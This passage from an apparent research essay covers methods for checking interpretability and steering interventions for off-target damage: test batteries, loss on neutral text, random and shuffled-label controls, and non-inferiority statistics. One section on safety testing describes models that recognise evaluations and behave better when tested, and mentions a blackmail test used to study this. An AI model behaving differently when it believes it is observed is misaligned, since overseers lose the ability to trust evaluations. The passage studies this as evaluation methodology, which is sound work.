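Even this wider battery wouldn't have been enough for a larger intervention. When the experimenter removed the units for sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together, the model's psychopathy score rose from 9% to 35% and its narcissism score from 20% to 36%. Removing the units for one trait had not affected the other two targeted traits. This is a good reason to test the final set of units as a whole, on traits outside the search as well as within it.

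The limit caused a different problem when the experimenter moved the medical search to Llama-3.1-8B. The limit was set on the same scale as the science score, which was smaller in Llama than in Qwen. A value that had worked for Qwen allowed almost no change in Llama, so the search stopped at five units and the repair appeared to fail. With a looser limit, the search found 14 units, and 19 of 30 answers were safe, up from 3. The original Llama gave 24 safe answers.

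This rescued the result but weakened the guard. The experimenter tried 13 settings after seeing the apparent failure, and turning the guard off did just as well in the comparison used to choose between them. It would be better to state the limit in a unit that carries over between models, such as a percentage of each model's own score, or to calibrate it beforehand on a separate behaviour. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, also found that results depend on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a setting that is safe in one model needs to be tested again in the next.

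The third problem was in the main Qwen result. Patching the 17 heads left science accuracy at 100% but raised the margin for the correct science answers by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for random units.

| Units patched | Change on medical questions | Change on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 selected heads | +8.0 | +4.3 |
| 17 random units | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Difference | 6.5 | 4.1 |

If the two scales are comparable, well over half of the selected heads' advantage on medical questions could come from a general effect, such as greater confidence on any multiple-choice question. Accuracy was already at its ceiling, so it couldn't reveal this. Checking only for losses would also have missed it, because the science score improved. That check is enough when the aim is to protect a model, but an unexplained gain on an unrelated task also counts against a claim that an effect is specific.

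For this reason, the experimenter relied on the written answers. These answers show that the patched model gives safer medical advice, but not that the 17 heads deal specifically with medical advice.

### Choosing the battery

A researcher can't test every behaviour, and the obvious ways of choosing a few don't work well. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models while steering one behaviour at a time. Steering one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. The median shift among these was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The smallest effect the experiment could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. Researchers should report this figure for every guard, because it shows how much damage could have gone unnoticed.

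The similarity between two behaviours' directions is a weak guide to whether steering one will affect the other. Measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They also have the same value whichever behaviour is steered, whereas side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

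However, side effects had enough structure to make a small battery of tests useful. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance, so measuring length and thoroughness would reveal a lot of unintended change. Those two measures wouldn't be sufficient, because about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

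Common benchmark scores can leave out unrelated behaviours. AxBench, a steering benchmark, combines ratings of whether an answer expresses the intended concept, addresses the instruction and reads fluently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that such a score measures a trade-off with capability but doesn't explicitly test off-target concepts.

Passing one battery of tests is also weak evidence that abilities outside it are intact. Raj retested the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the guard had not protected, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. In the protected benchmarks a model chooses between given answers, while GSM8K requires several steps of written reasoning, so small disturbances may have more chances to cause an error.

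Measured side effects depend on the strength of an intervention as well as the choice of tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 11 measures of side effects and found that side effects generally grew with the target effect. A fair comparison therefore sets methods to the same target effect before measuring damage, as Wybitul and colleagues did for unlearning. Prompting is also a useful baseline. On both models that Yang and colleagues tested, no steering method achieved a larger target effect than their main prompting method without greater side effects overall.

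### Loss on neutral text

The simplest general guard is to measure the model's loss on ordinary text, or equivalently its perplexity. This takes little compute, needs no labels, and detects damage that a multiple-choice test might miss. But because the loss is an average over ordinary text, it barely reflects situations that are rare in that text.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text. They compared fine-tuning with ablating a few of the 11,611 connections between components. Both methods were meant to raise the loss on toxic text and keep it low on web text. To check for off-target damage, Li and colleagues then measured the loss on new web text, both alone and after a toxic passage.

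| Model | Toxicity on the worst prompts (0–1) | Loss on neutral text | Loss on neutral text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| 12 connections ablated | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections ablated | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output and passed the ordinary guard, with slightly lower loss than the original model. But after a toxic passage, the fine-tuned model's loss on neutral text was 2.8 nats higher than the original's, making its perplexity about 16 times as high. It had stopped writing toxic text partly by becoming incoherent whenever the prompt was toxic. The ablations removed much less of the toxicity but did almost no damage on either test. A neutral-text guard should therefore include neutral text that follows a context that triggers the target behaviour.

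Whether a rise in loss after ablation indicates off-target damage depends on the text. Mechanistic Validity's *D04 — Cross-Entropy Delta*, a guide to measuring circuits, treats the rise as evidence that a circuit is necessary. That is reasonable on prompts that require the behaviour, but on unrelated text the same rise would be a sign of damage. Ordinary web text contains some examples of most behaviours, so even a perfectly specific ablation can raise the loss on it. For example, removing the model's ability to identify indirect objects should raise its loss slightly on any text that contains them, and a limit that allowed no rise would wrongly reject that ablation. A limit chosen for zero ablation may also not suit mean ablation, which usually raises the loss less.

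KL divergence from the original model's predictions is a stricter guard than loss. Loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, and improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others. KL divergence is positive whenever the predictions change, even if they improve, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean harm.

### Random directions as controls

An intervention can stay within the limits on off-target loss and still produce a gain on the target that other directions might produce too. To test for this, researchers repeat the intervention with a direction that should have no particular connection to the target, usually a random direction of the same length.

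*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used random directions as a baseline for off-target effects. The study steered a model with directions for different working styles, measured how much each direction changed styles it wasn't meant to change, and subtracted the effect of random directions. Average off-target effects of 18.5 to 51.8 points remained, so the size of the disturbance alone didn't explain them. The paper describes the baseline as a control only for that size. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the model's activations normally vary, and later layers may hardly respond to it.

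*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) made the comparison fairer by matching directions on how much they disturb the model instead of on length. It scaled each direction until it caused the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, then compared the effects on the target. It also tried two stricter controls: random directions drawn from the eight main directions in which activations vary, and directions computed from the same examples as the real one but with shuffled labels.

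A steering direction is often the average difference in activations between examples that show the behaviour and matched examples that don't. Shuffling the labels, which reverses each pair's difference with probability one half, is meant to remove the behaviour and keep everything else about the construction. This fails if every pair gives the same difference, *d*. The shuffled average is then a multiple of *d*, and rescaling it to a standard length gives *d* or −*d*, so the control is either the real direction or its exact opposite. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the rescaling cancels out the smaller average.

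Real pairs don't agree perfectly, so the overlap is only partial. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for it:

spread of cosine similarity ≈ typical size of the differences along the real direction / typical length of the differences

Both typical values are root mean squares, and the spread is a standard deviation. For a direction that reduces sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, the formula gave a spread of 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58. The table compares the three kinds of control with the real direction, whose effect was 4.23 logits.

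| Control (320 directions each) | Spread of cosine similarity with the real direction | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Number that beat the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the main directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The average effect of the real direction passed the test against the first two controls but failed against shuffled labels (adjusted p = 0.016, threshold 0.01). All four shuffled directions that beat it had a cosine similarity with it above 0.80, so they were close copies of it, and the failure doesn't show that the effect is generic. Raj also used shuffled labels and found almost no effect on average, but about half of the shuffled directions shift the behaviour in the opposite direction, so effects can cancel in the average even when the directions overlap with the real one. Reporting the cosine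 similarities alongside the effects avoids both misreadings.

The size of the generic part can also depend on the metric. In the medical experiment, the experimenter added a "bad advice" direction to the original model. The multiple-choice margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction lowered it only to 19.9. The number of safe written answers, out of 15, fell from 14 to 9 with the bad-advice direction and to 12 with the random one. The random direction therefore had about a fifth of the bad-advice direction's effect on the margin but two-fifths of its effect on the written answers, so the effect looks more specific when measured by the margin.

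### Controls in safety testing

AI companies have begun to report such controls in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than it would otherwise. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic researchers studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by steering the model to mention less often that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) also covers evaluation awareness. A passage quoted in *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* describes suppressing the relevant representations and measuring the effect on a range of alignment tests.

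Controls matter here because steering might cause bad behaviour directly, without changing whether the model recognises the test. A system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that random controls had "substantially smaller effects" than the main steering direction.

Random directions may be too easy a comparison, however. A British government team repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using controls built from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation awareness. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this direction changed behaviour about as much as the directions meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The team also monitored maths and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering didn't badly damage the model, but such benchmarks can't rule out this kind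 of effect. A direction built from real sentences lies closer to the model's normal activations than a random one, which may be why it had so much influence.

### A direction that failed validation

Another possible control is a direction that was built in the same way as the real one but failed an earlier test. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. They averaged the differences between the model's activations when it gave in and when it held firm on the same question. To pass validation, a direction had to separate the two outcomes on new questions with a score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels.

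They then projected each direction out of the residual stream at every layer.

| Model | Validation score | Change in capitulation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (pass) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Aamir and Bin Adil treat the 1.5B model as a negative control. They conclude that ablating its direction did nothing, and that the effect in the 7B model therefore came from removing a specific mechanism. The data don't support this, because the interval for the failed direction includes −4.8, the effect they credit in the 7B model. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The Llama interval does exclude −4.8, but that direction had passed validation, so it can't serve as the failed control.

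The control also came from a different, smaller model, which might respond differently to losing any direction. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the model. Ablating a rejected direction in Qwen2.5-7B itself, at the same layers and on the same questions, would have been a better test, ideally with the two directions matched for KL divergence on neutral text.

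### Showing that little was lost

The capitulation study treats an interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect, and guards often contain the same mistake. A test that finds no significant drop may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose a model answers 95% of 200 questions correctly. The margin of error on that score is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.030, or 3 points

This score alone can't verify that an intervention costs less than 2 points. Asking the same 200 questions before and after the intervention helps, because the difficulty of the questions no longer adds noise. What matters then is how many answers changed. If gains and losses roughly balance, the margin is:

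1.96 × √(share of answers that changed / number of questions)

If five answers get worse and five get better, 5% have changed. The net change is zero, but the margin is 3.1 points, so a loss of more than 2 points is still plausible. If only one answer changes in each direction, the margin is 1.4 points, and the researcher can reasonably claim that the limit held. If no answers change, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. A common rule of thumb is to use 3 divided by the number of questions as the upper bound on the loss, which is 1.5 points here.

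When 5% of answers change, bringing the margin down to 2 points takes about 480 questions. Even then, a harmless intervention would pass only half the time, because chance would often produce a small apparent loss. Passing 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many questions.

A guard should therefore accept an intervention only if the whole confidence interval lies above the limit, as Raj required. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose accuracy on the 200 questions falls from 95% to 92%, with 12 answers lost and 6 gained. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −7.1 to +1.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the intervention passes a rule of "no significant drop". It fails a non-inferiority test with a 2-point limit, because the true drop could be as large as 7 points.

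Raj's maths results show how badly the weaker rule can fail. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions. The confidence interval included zero in 42 of the 56 cases, so three-quarters of the interventions would have passed, even though the average loss was over 10 points.

The stricter rule also rejects harmless interventions when the test is small. One of Raj's benchmarks had 1,172 questions in the final test. With a 1-point limit, an intervention that caused no net loss would still fail if it changed more than about 3% of the answers. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at this limit may partly reflect statistical uncertainty rather than damage.

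A harmless intervention is more likely to fail at least one test in a larger battery. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing all of them in a battery of three, but only an 11% chance in a battery of ten. A researcher who adds tests should also add questions to each test or accept a looser limit.

### When the guard rejects part of the mechanism

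A strict guard can also exclude shared components that belong to the mechanism, such as a head that retrieves names for many tasks. As the limit gets stricter, the final set will consist more of components that only this behaviour uses.

How serious this is depends on the purpose of the search. Someone repairing a model should reject the shared head, because removing it would do more harm than good, but someone explaining the behaviour should keep it on the list, marked as shared. The 12 units found in the sycophancy search may be a reasonable target for an edit, but they are an incomplete explanation, because most of the behaviour survived without them and some of what supports it may lie in components that the guard excluded.

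A guarded search also can't show that a behaviour has its own separate machinery, because the search keeps only units that look separate. Testing that claim requires running the search without the guard and measuring how much damage the resulting set does elsewhere. Publishing both sets, with the rejected units and the test each one failed, would let readers see how much of the mechanism the guard removed. Repeating the search at several limits on off-target damage, as Raj did with steering strengths, would show whether the target effect depends on tolerating more damage.

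A finer intervention sometimes avoids the choice. Li and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, partly because one component can serve several functions. When a head is shared, researchers can cut only its connection to the part of the network that uses it for the target behaviour. If that behaviour disappears and performance on the battery does not drop, the head was part of the mechanism and failed the guard only because the first intervention was too coarse.
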